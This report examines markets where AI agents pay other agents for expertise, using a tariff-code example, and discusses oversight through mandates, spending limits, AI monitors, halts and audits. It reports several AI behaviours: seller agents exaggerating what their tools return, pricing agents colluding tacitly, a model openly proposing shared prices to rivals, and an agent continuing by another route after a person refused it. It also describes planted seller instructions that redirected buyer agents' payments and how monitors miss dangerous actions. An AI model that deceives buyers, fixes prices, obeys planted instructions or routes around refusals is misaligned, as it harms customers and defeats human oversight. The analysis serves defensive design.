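Chainalysis's measurements of wallet behaviour seem more encouraging. According to Grigera Naón, the typical new wallet in late 2025 took 73 days to start spending after its first deposit, but by the third quarter of 2026 it took 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. The article suggests that developers have moved from one-off experiments to continuing work. But the same figures could come from an operator that fills hundreds of wallets to pay itself, since those wallets would also spend at once and be refilled regularly.

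### What agents buy

More than 87% of the payments that Chainalysis counted were for less than 10 cents. However, TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports that payments above a dollar carried 95% of the value on Base.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about the Chainalysis report, describes the main categories of what AI agents buy. The largest is model inference, which means paying for a language model's answer. Data and search come next, including prices, news summaries and academic papers. Smaller categories include financial information and security audits of code.

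Search results and market prices are data that an agent still needs expertise to use. Whether inference counts as expertise is less clear. Some agents pay a more capable model for help with a difficult task, which gives the buyer the same kind of help as hiring an expert. But the seller offers general ability, so these sales are evidence of demand for better general models as much as for specialists.

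Code audits come closest to the expertise discussed so far. A promotional article in ChainCatcher describes AgentLISA, which checks blockchain programs for security flaws and takes payment through x402. An audit, like a tariff code, is hard for the buyer to judge, because both careful and careless auditors may report no flaws. According to FintecDaily, wallets from China account for about 90% of payments in this category, mainly to AgentLISA. Because so many of these payments go to one seller, they aren't evidence that experts can compete for customers.

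Hodge sorted the sales by month and found that the mix kept changing. Speculation dominated in late 2025, and much of it was apparently the creation of meme tokens. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract. AI services returned in mid-2026, this time through a *router*, an intermediary that passes agents' payments on to sellers. Neither Chainalysis nor TRM Labs gives a separate total for expertise.

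### Olas and its Mech Marketplace

A few marketplaces exist specifically for agents to hire other agents. One of the oldest belongs to Olas, a blockchain project that calls its specialised sellers Mechs. A buyer agent posts a request on a blockchain, and a Mech does the work elsewhere and delivers the result through the blockchain. Olas gives the example of an agent that writes social media posts but can't make pictures, so it hires another agent to make them.

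Olas opened the Mech Marketplace in February 2025 and claimed that its agents had already made more than two million transactions with one another (Olas, 2025). RNWY, an independent index of agents, later counted about 359,000 jobs on the marketplace itself, across four blockchains. Most were on Gnosis, where the typical fee was about one cent. If every job had cost that much, total sales would have been about $3,600.

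This marketplace is closer to the idea of expert agents than most x402 trade, since its sellers offer finished tasks and its buyers are agents. But the income would not support even one seller with costs like the tariff expert's. The trade also seems to depend on the project's own software. Olas says the requests come from agents within Olas and lists predictions as one of the main categories. Its agents include a group that bets on future events, so a single popular program could account for much of the demand. Olas (2026) also reports that it retired its older Mech agents in early 2026, so earlier totals are a poor guide to current activity.

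### Purchases the counts miss

The importer's agent might get its tariff codes through an account that a developer opened with the seller. The importer would pay a monthly bill, and no blockchain would record the purchases. Purchases through ordinary accounts could be worth far more than all x402 trade, but only the sellers and their payment companies know the amounts. A developer has usually chosen the seller in advance, so these sales would show that agents use bought expertise, but not that they can choose it themselves.

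Card payments, which MPP also supports, are missing too. With prepaid balances and payment channels, thousands of sales can appear as a few blockchain transactions. If agents move to these cheaper methods, the number of recorded payments could fall even as they buy more from each other.

The measurements show that programs can make very small payments in huge numbers, but only a tiny part of this trade is demonstrably independent. The measurements provide no good evidence yet of broad demand for specialist answers, and they cannot show whether a seller delivered, whether its answer was right, or whether the buyer gained from the purchase. Sellers' own accounts would be more informative, especially if they showed how many unrelated customers came back after learning how good the answers were.

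## Manipulation, collusion and crashes

Independent trade between agents is still too small to show how a large market would fail. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers can let sellers cheat without anyone losing real money. A failure may harm a single deceived buyer, or every customer of sellers that collude to keep prices high. A shared error or a sudden rush could hit most of the market at once.

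### *Magentic Marketplace*

Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft with AI agents on both sides (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). Its larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent can search a directory, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay.

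An order that lacks any required item or feature is worth nothing to the customer. A complete order is worth twice the average price of its items. If the items usually cost $11 in total, a customer who pays $10 gains $12 if the order is complete and loses $10 if it is not. The researchers called the sum of these gains and losses consumer welfare.

The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When an agent received the three best-matching businesses at the start, several of the leading models came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and sort through the results, but the leading models still beat a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores other features.

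Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. Microsoft Research's project summary, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), reports that raising the limit from 3 results to 100 reduced welfare from 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4, from 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5 and from 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1. The project's paper reports a 44% loss for GPT-5, which would leave it nearer 1,100. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more.

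Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini contacted far more as the list grew, but its welfare still fell from 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text an agent works with and make an early poor offer more likely. Early offers matter because the agents rarely waited for a better one.

### The advantage of answering first

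Every model that reliably completed purchases favoured the offer that arrived first, taking it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never taking the third. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o took the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% of the time and Gemini 87%. These rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 purchases. That is too few to rank the models, but chance is unlikely to explain a preference they all share.

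The order of businesses in the directory had little effect on the leading models. A small open model, Qwen3-4b, chose the third of three identical businesses 57% of the time in one market and 67% in the other.

In a market for tariff codes, a bias towards early offers would reward sellers for guessing. A seller that returns the obvious heading in a tenth of a second would beat one that spends five seconds checking the chapter notes. The importer could prevent this with ordinary software that collects offers until a deadline, shuffles them and shows them to the agent together. Sealed bids, as in *Diagon*, have the same effect.

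### Persuasion and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions:

- *False credentials* were invented awards and certificates.
- *False popularity* was made up of invented reviews and customer numbers.
- *Scare tactics* warned that competitors were unsafe.
- *Planted instructions* imitated commands from whoever runs the buyer's agent. A mild version told the agent to choose the seller, and a stronger one invented an emergency involving its competitors.

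Instructions planted in a seller's description can work because a language model receives the description and its principal's orders as one stream of text. Nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions the model should follow.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every kind of manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the stronger planted instructions. Planted instructions caused GPT-4o and two of the small open models to send all payments to the dishonest business. The two open models also paid that business more often when it used false credentials or false claims of popularity.

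An importer has good reason to use a cheap model for a 40-cent decision, but the cheap models in this test were among the easiest to deceive. A safer design would have one model read the sellers' text and give the ordinary software that controls the payment only fixed fields, such as the price and the ten digits. A planted instruction could then corrupt a field but could not redirect the money. False credentials would still get through unless the software checked them against an outside record.

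The simulated market had no ratings, and neither side learned from experience, so buyers could not avoid a business that had cheated them before. But the test may also understate the danger because it used only a few fixed texts. A real seller could try thousands of variants on a popular buyer model and keep the one that worked best.

### Inflated claims by the models of 2026

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models, though it tests exaggeration rather than planted instructions. It used ten real tools that provide data about Amazon and ten that provide data about Instagram. The researchers ran each tool on the 360 questions about its platform, such as what a product's sales rank is, and recorded which tools could answer. Buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a tool for each question after reading only short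 descriptions. Each tool had a seller agent that saw an example of the tool's real output and could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds, with the sole goal of getting the tool selected more often.

Sellers on all five models tested began to claim data that their tools did not reliably return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers' success never ended more than seven points below its starting level. Their success often rose, because longer lists of data fields helped buyers identify the capable tools.

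With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half of the fields listed in a typical description were missing from the output the seller had seen. Sellers also copied one another's wording until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Buyers then took the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. Their success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram questions, it fell from 77% to 40%.

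The buyers already ran on strong models, so a better model is not enough to protect a buyer that can see only descriptions. In a shorter test, Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included one extra sentence telling them to claim only what their tools return. But the seller's owner writes those instructions and gains from leaving that sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces publish what each tool has returned.

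Buyers in this experiment had no memory of earlier questions. A real agent would soon stop using a tool that returned nothing, but would find a bad tariff expert much harder to spot. The experiment also did not test planted instructions or the order in which offers arrive, so the findings on those still come from 2025 models.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

Sellers that describe their products honestly can still harm buyers if none of them undercuts the others. Suppose two experts sell identical tariff codes that cost one cent to compute. Buyers purchase 100 a day, choose the cheaper seller, and split evenly if the prices are equal. At 40 cents, each expert makes $19.50 a day. If one cuts its price to 39 cents, it makes $38 that day. But if the other retaliates the next day and the price falls to one cent, neither makes anything from then on. After two days, the seller that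 cut its price has earned $38, when it would have earned $39 if both had stayed at 40 cents.

Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Each seller keeps its price up because it expects rivals to retaliate against a cut, so the sellers don't need to communicate. The faster a rival reacts, the less a price cut earns. Agents can react within seconds, and under x402 a seller's server sends its price to any program that requests it, so sellers can monitor one another's prices constantly. A price far above the cost of computing doesn't prove collusion, though, because an expert agent's price also has to cover its training and data.

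*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported the first result of this kind with language models. Two GPT-4 agents, instructed to maximise long-run profit, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write plans for its next round. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

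Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. When the instructions stressed profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist owning both would have. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. A merchant could therefore raise prices for its customers through instructions whose wording seemed harmless.

Few of the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those that did were meant to avoid them. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a warning against price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. This effect is modest, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

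An updated version of the paper repeats the test with GPT-5.2. Goods cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average. In a separate experiment with GPT-4, pairs of bidders in an auction often bid well below what the item was worth to them when their instructions stressed low payments. Sellers bidding to answer a tariff question might similarly keep their bids high, at least in auctions where the winner receives what it bid.

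Agents that can communicate with each other may fix prices openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Records of the agents' messages would at least reveal this kind of price-fixing.

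### New sellers and different sellers

The usual objection to these experiments is that real markets are more complex. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market was simple and lasted a fixed time. It had two sellers, no new ones could enter, and a formula simulated the customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied some of these conditions, mostly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. In their experiments, a "patient" agent aims for long-term profit and a "short-sighted" one for immediate profit.

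| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| One language model and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

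Adding a third seller left buyers worse off, and prices came close to the competitive level only when there were five. A market with three tariff experts might therefore look competitive when it is not. Differences between sellers usually helped buyers, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Keppo and colleagues ran a separate market for each number of sellers, so they did not test what happens when a newcomer enters a market that has already settled on a high price. In the tariff example, a newcomer has no sales to lose and could win all 100 daily sales by charging 39 cents. The existing sellers could respond by charging one cent until the newcomer left. That threat would deter a newcomer that had to spend $50,000 a year on data, but not one that ran a free public model. A lower price also wins few customers if buying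 agents take the first offer or never leave their usual seller.

Collusion should be hardest when sellers offer identical goods, because the cheapest seller takes every sale. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that most standard pricing programs ended up setting prices near cost in such a market, but language models that set a price every round and saw their rivals' full price history kept prices high. Language models that saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices.

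The second arrangement is also much cheaper to run, and sellers of 40-cent answers may choose it for that reason alone. An auditor that inspected only the model and its instructions would miss the settings that caused the difference.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though it concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that had a single local competitor. Profit margins rose after both competitors adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

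Marketplaces could also collude with sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents. If agents favour early offers, for example, a platform could charge some sellers to deliver their offers sooner, and those sellers could recover the fee through higher prices.

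### Errors that experts share

Even honest, competitive sellers can fail at the same time. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes by AI buyers need not distort prices in a large market if the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, which would not cancel out. Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful.

Suppose each expert is right on 90% of hard shipments, and the importer uses the code that at least two of the three agree on. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

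0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If all three experts run on one model and always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%, and the importer has paid for two extra answers that don't improve accuracy.

A mix of shared and independent errors is more likely. Suppose 5% of hard shipments fall into a blind spot that misleads all three experts, and their remaining errors are independent. Each expert is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on about 5.8% of these shipments. Adding more experts with the same blind spot could not bring that below 5%. The table assumes that each of the two extra opinions costs 40 cents, plus 10 cents in transaction fees.

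| Experts' errors | One expert wrong | Majority of three wrong | Two extra opinions pay if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | $13.89 |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 10% | 5.8% | $23.59 |
| All shared | 10% | 10% | Never |

The size of the blind spot in this example is hypothetical. To measure the real one, an importer would have to compare sellers' answers on shipments that customs has already ruled on. Asking sellers which model they use would help if they answered truthfully, but two sellers using different models can still make the same error if both models learned it from the same documents.

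A shared error can also spread for a long time before anyone notices. Suppose ten experts each sell 125,000 codes a year, and an update to the model they all use makes 1% of their answers wrong. After six months, importers would have made 6,250 false declarations. If customs catches one in twenty, it would have noticed about 310, which might look like unrelated mistakes by different companies.

### Loops and rushes

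An expert agent may hire a second agent, which hires a third, and this *delegation chain* can loop back to an agent already in it. For example, a classifier that cannot confidently classify the filament might consult a materials expert, which consults a customs expert, which queries the original classifier. If the classifier repeats its first guess, that guess returns to it as apparent confirmation from two other experts.

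Loops can also waste money. If every agent splits its task in two and buys both halves for 40 cents each, the tenth level of hiring alone involves 1,024 purchases and costs $409.60. If the importer agreed a fixed price of 40 cents at the start, a seller further down the chain bears the loss. With a metered price, the importer might have to pay. A request that listed the agents already involved and limited further hiring would prevent both problems, provided every agent in the chain complied.

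Speed is another danger. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a warning, because the usual explanation is that automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could respond.

The comparison with expert agents is imperfect. A falling share price can prompt owners to sell, which lowers the price further, but an importer that has bought a tariff code has nothing it needs to sell. A rush of questions is more likely to overload the experts. Suppose ten experts can each answer 1,000 questions a minute and normally receive 800. If a fault at one model provider shuts down three of them, the other seven will each receive about 1,143 questions a minute. They will slow down or fail, and agents that automatically repeat unanswered questions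 will add to the load.

Ratings could set off a similar rush. If thousands of agents follow the same public score, one bad report, true or false, might send them all to the next seller on the list at once. Automatic halts could interrupt a rush, but importers would be unable to get codes until the halt ended.

### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by two properties. An economy is *intentional* if somebody designed it for a purpose, and *emergent* if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. It is *permeable* if events inside it can affect the human economy and the other way round, and *impermeable*, or sealed, if they can't. Existing and imagined markets can be sorted in the same way:

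| | Permeable | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Today's x402 trade, which uses tokens worth real dollars | Agents that trade only with one another because trading with people is impractical |
| Intentional | A supervised market with its own currency and controlled exchange into dollars | Test markets such as *Diagon* and *Magentic Marketplace* |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable agent economy unless someone intervenes. In practice, agents would simply take part in the ordinary economy. No single company or government can decide how permeable the agent economy is, because that depends on what everyone else connects to it. A company that kept its agents out would give up useful trades without making the whole system much safer.

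They also predict *high-frequency negotiation*, in which agents bargain in rapid succession, much as trading programs deal in shares. If two people's assistants want the same holiday flat, for example, one could give it up for a payment and spend the money on something its user cares about more. Agents that bargain faster could find more such exchanges. Faster bargaining could also widen the gap between people with strong and weak agents, a gap that *Project Deal* already found in single bargains.

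One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchange into ordinary money. If the importer puts $40 into credits and their value halves overnight, it loses $20, but the damage stops there if its other business does not depend on credits. A separate currency does not protect the importer from bad advice, however, because a false code costs it $50 whether it paid for the code in credits or dollars.

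### Could a sealed market be useful?

Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", but also suggest that agents for high-risk sectors may first need testing in one. These statements are compatible if the first refers to markets that serve the wider economy and the second refers to experiments. An importer needs to use the code outside the market, in its customs declaration. Sellers need ordinary money to pay for computing and data, so credits they could never exchange for it would not keep them in business.

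People can still learn from a sealed market. The importer could let its agent spend play money on codes for old shipments that customs has already ruled on. It would learn which sellers are accurate, whether they tend to make the same mistakes and whether its agent obeys planted instructions, without risking a real declaration. *Magentic Marketplace* was useful in the same way.

As with other tests of sellers, agents that recognise the questions may score higher than they should, and the old rulings may be in their training data. The test would therefore identify bad agents more reliably than good ones.

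As a step between a test market and an open one, the importer could buy codes with real money but hold each batch for an hour before using it in a declaration. The delay would give software time to compare the batch with past declarations, and a person time to stop it if an unusual number of codes had changed. This would catch a sudden fault in a shared model, but not an error the model had always made.

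## Human oversight of trades too small and fast to review

If a person who earns $30 an hour spends one minute checking a tariff code bought for 40 cents, the check costs 50 cents. A parcel carrier that bought 10,000 codes a day would need 167 hours of checking every day, or 21 people checking for eight hours each. It would pay $5,000 a day for the checking and $4,000 for the codes.

Xu calls human approval an "impossible bottleneck" for payments between agents and adds that oversight costs far more than the payments themselves. Lack of time is a real obstacle, but comparing the cost of oversight with the payment is misleading because a check also helps prevent errors in the customs declaration. If the expert gets 4% of codes wrong and each error costs the importer $50, the average loss is $2 per code. A 50-cent check would be worthwhile if it caught more than a quarter of the wrong codes.

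Approving every purchase also takes more human time than any other kind of oversight. People can instead set rules in advance, then review only the exceptions and a sample of the other purchases.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers are much less likely to catch an error after they have already handled many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

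If someone reviewing tariff codes did as badly, a 50-cent check would save 27 cents on average, and only 10 cents after the first 50 codes. A wrong code is probably harder to spot than a dangerous command, although an importer's employee would have more to lose from a mistake than a tester in an artificial project.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This gap suggests that a reviewer does better with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones, though plans may just give people more to disagree with.

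The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to send 40 cents to a string of letters and digits would also leave out the effect of approving it. The importer's employee needs to see that the new code lowers the duty on this shipment by $600.

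*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails. Approval records do not reveal it, because tired reviewers and satisfied reviewers both click "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Attackers could exploit overloaded reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

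### Mandates

The first controls apply before the trade. One is the *mandate*, a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. Google announced a standard for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Each can be *open*, which means that it sets limits for purchases still to come, or *closed*, which means that it authorises one particular purchase. For the tariff code, the sequence would run like this:

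1. An employee of the importer reads the limits on a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, and signs the open mandates. They name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The importer's agent chooses an expert. The expert signs a description of the sale, including the price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for this sale. A digital fingerprint of the expert's description ties the two together.
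4. The expert checks the checkout mandate against the employee's limits. The company that holds the importer's card or wallet checks the payment mandate.
5. The expert and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions from hijacking a language model, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and run the checks in ordinary code. A hijacked agent can still make a bad purchase, but only within the limits the employee signed. An expert that is unsure whether it can meet those limits can require the employee to return and confirm the purchase.

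The importer could set its limits as follows:

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it misses | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 cents per code | A single $50 mistake | Many useless purchases | Wallet or card provider |
| Budget | $40 for up to 100 codes | Runaway spending | Bad advice within the budget | Wallet or card provider, which must keep a running total |
| Approved sellers | Five experts the importer has tested | Strangers with fake reviews | An approved expert that switches to a cheaper model | Wallet or card provider, using the importer's list |
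| Permitted goods | Ten-digit US codes only | An order for a six-digit code | A wrong ten-digit code | The expert |
| Forbidden subjects | No customer names; no goods that need an export licence | Questions with a forbidden name or product | Clues in an ordinary description | The importer's own software |

The first three limits are the strongest because the company that enforces them gains nothing from the sale. A dishonest expert could ignore the limit on permitted goods, since only the expert checks it. AP2 has no rule about what an agent may reveal in its question, so the importer's own system has to block forbidden subjects before the question is sent.

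An hour spent vetting an expert for the list of approved sellers costs the importer $30, or three cents per code when spread over 1,000 codes. However, the list removes part of the market's appeal, because the agent can no longer buy from an expert it has just discovered. As a compromise, the importer could let the agent spend up to a dollar a day with unapproved sellers and use their codes only after a second check.

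AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how one agent can pass a mandate to another or how to resolve disputes, though it specifies what counts as evidence in them. AP2 also records amounts in whole cents, so it can authorise a 40-cent code but cannot represent a single payment of a tenth of a cent in dollars.

### Spending limits already on sale

Companies can already buy simpler controls. AWS's *Agents that transact* (May 2026) announced a preview of AgentCore payments, an Amazon cloud service that pays for x402 services on an agent's behalf. A developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe's Privy and sets a spending limit. According to Privy, the AWS service stores the credentials, enforces the limit, and signs and records each payment. The language model therefore never needs to hold the credentials, and a seller cannot persuade it to raise the limit.

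The limit applies to a *session*. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, a session has an expiry time and, optionally, a budget, and the service refuses further payments once the agent reaches either. One of AWS's examples allows $100 in 60 minutes, which would buy 250 tariff codes. But a developer who lets software open a new session every hour in effect allows $2,400 a day. The importer also needs a limit on the total across sessions, and a person should have to approve any increase.

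AWS's AgentCore payments service left preview in August. It now also supports MPP and metered x402 prices, where the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges up to that amount (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

None of AWS's announcements mentions a check on whether the purchased answer was correct. An importer could stay within a spending limit all year and still file hundreds of false declarations. Alarms triggered only by large payments would not catch the problem either because, as TRM Labs has warned, very small payments fall below their thresholds.

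### Escalation during the trade

*Escalation* means stopping an action and passing the decision to a human. The importer's agent might escalate if an expert is new, if the goods need a licence, or if two experts disagree. Such rules can easily be too broad. Under the earlier assumptions, two experts that are each right 96% of the time would disagree on about 8% of shipments. For the parcel carrier, that is 800 disagreements a day, which would take 67 hours to review at five minutes each.

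*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a budget for this reason. It compares a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth they are likely to approve a malicious one out of habit. The carrier could escalate only the disagreements where a mistake would be expensive, and let software choose the safer code for the rest.

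Some makers of agents have reached similar conclusions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Perplexity and Anthropic told the same consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability.

A refusal also has to stop the agent from getting the same thing another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If an employee refuses a purchase from one expert, the agent might buy the same advice from a reseller. The refusal should therefore change the limits in the wallet's software, where the agent cannot work around it, and not just add a line to the agent's instructions.

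### AI monitors

A second AI model can review every action faster than people can. In Anthropic's test, the automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it missed. Its performance did not decline during long sessions.

Anthropic, which sells the product, does not give a false-alarm rate for this test in its article. The rate matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points to the 11% it missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

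Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version. A quick filter flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower step then reasons about them. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. Adding the second step cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

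For the carrier's 10,000 daily trades, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would mean 850 needless escalations and 71 hours of work, while a rate of 0.4% would mean 40 and just over three hours. A monitor for purchases would have different error rates, but the carrier would still have to choose between overwhelming the reviewer and missing more bad trades.

Anthropic's monitor is shown the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve an action, and instructions planted in that text cannot reach it directly. A monitor for the importer could likewise be shown only the employee's instructions and the proposed purchase. If the monitor blocks an action, Claude Code normally looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks a person.

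In the cases Anthropic examined, the monitor's most common mistake was to recognise the danger but wrongly conclude that the user had agreed to it. A signed mandate should help, because it states exactly what the user has permitted. Willison's worry is harder to address. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions make a harmful download look like a normal step in a test. An expert could likewise tell the importer's agent to fetch a "tariff update" from a site that steals its data.

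An unauthorised purchase is also much easier to catch than a wrong tariff code, because a monitor would need the same expertise as the seller to spot the wrong code.

### Automatic halts

A halt stops a whole group of trades without waiting for anyone to review them. The carrier buys 10,000 codes a day, or about seven a minute. If its software stopped buying after 50 purchases in one minute, a runaway loop could cost at most $20 before the halt. The carrier could also halt purchases from one expert if many of that expert's codes suddenly differed from those in past declarations for the same products.

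Halts do not catch mistakes that an expert has always made, and they delay honest trades. It makes sense to stop only the affected expert where possible, and to decide in advance who may restart purchases, because a halt at night could otherwise hold up shipments until morning. Software outside the agent should impose the halt and enforce the wallet's limits.

### Logs

After the trade, a log lets people reconstruct what happened. To trace a false code, the importer needs a log that contains the mandate, the question, the competing offers, the answer, the payment and, eventually, the customs ruling. AP2's receipts prove what the employee authorised and which sale the agent completed. AWS records payments alongside the technical traces that developers already use to follow an agent's work. The importer still has to add the answer and the ruling.

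A log is useful for catching problems only if someone searches it. The importer should keep its own copy, where neither the agent nor the expert can change it, for as long as customs can still correct a declaration. Rules on how long to keep AP2 evidence are outside the protocol's scope.

### How many trades to audit

An audit is a careful check of a sample of trades. Let *q* be the share of trades that are bad. A randomly chosen trade is good with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that all *n* trades in a sample are good is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad trade, that has to be at most 5%:

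(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *q*) is negative. If 1% of trades are bad, the result is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 checks. A ten-minute check costs $5.

| Share of trades that are bad | Random checks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $145 |
| 5% | 59 | $295 |
| 1% | 299 | $1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $14,975 |

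The required sample size barely depends on the total number of trades when that number is large. The carrier buys 300,000 codes a month, so a monthly audit of 299 would add half a cent to the cost of each code. An importer that buys 500 codes a year would need to check 225 of them to have the same chance of finding at least one of five bad trades. Small buyers would do better to share an auditor, for example through a marketplace.

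The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad trade. If the auditor recognises only half, the sample has to grow from 299 to 598. If the auditor recognises only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught them, it has to grow to 2,202. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measures that do not depend on a reviewer's alertness, including breaks, rotation between tasks and *canaries* (planted test cases). If the importer hides 20 codes it knows to be wrong among the real ones and the auditor finds ten, the importer knows roughly how much to enlarge the sample. The paper also recommends that nobody should review work whose approval benefits them, which would rule out an auditor whose bonus depends on how quickly shipments clear.

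### Rare and expensive errors

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose that on one day, ten of the carrier's 10,000 codes are for shipments where a mistake would cost $50,000, and one of those ten codes is wrong. A random sample of 299 codes has only a 3% chance of including it.

Checking all ten costs $50 and finds the mistake. If the auditor then picks the other 289 codes at random from the ordinary shipments, and we assume as before that 1% of those trades are bad, the chance of finding a bad one falls only from 95% to 94.5%. The audit costs the same in total and protects far better against the largest loss.

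The same reasoning shows which codes are worth checking before the carrier files the declaration. If an expert is wrong 4% of the time, a $5 check that always catches the mistake is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $125. Ordinary shipments with $50 at stake fall below that threshold, so checking a sample of them is enough. The carrier should estimate the amount at stake from its own records, because an agent or an expert could understate it to avoid a check.

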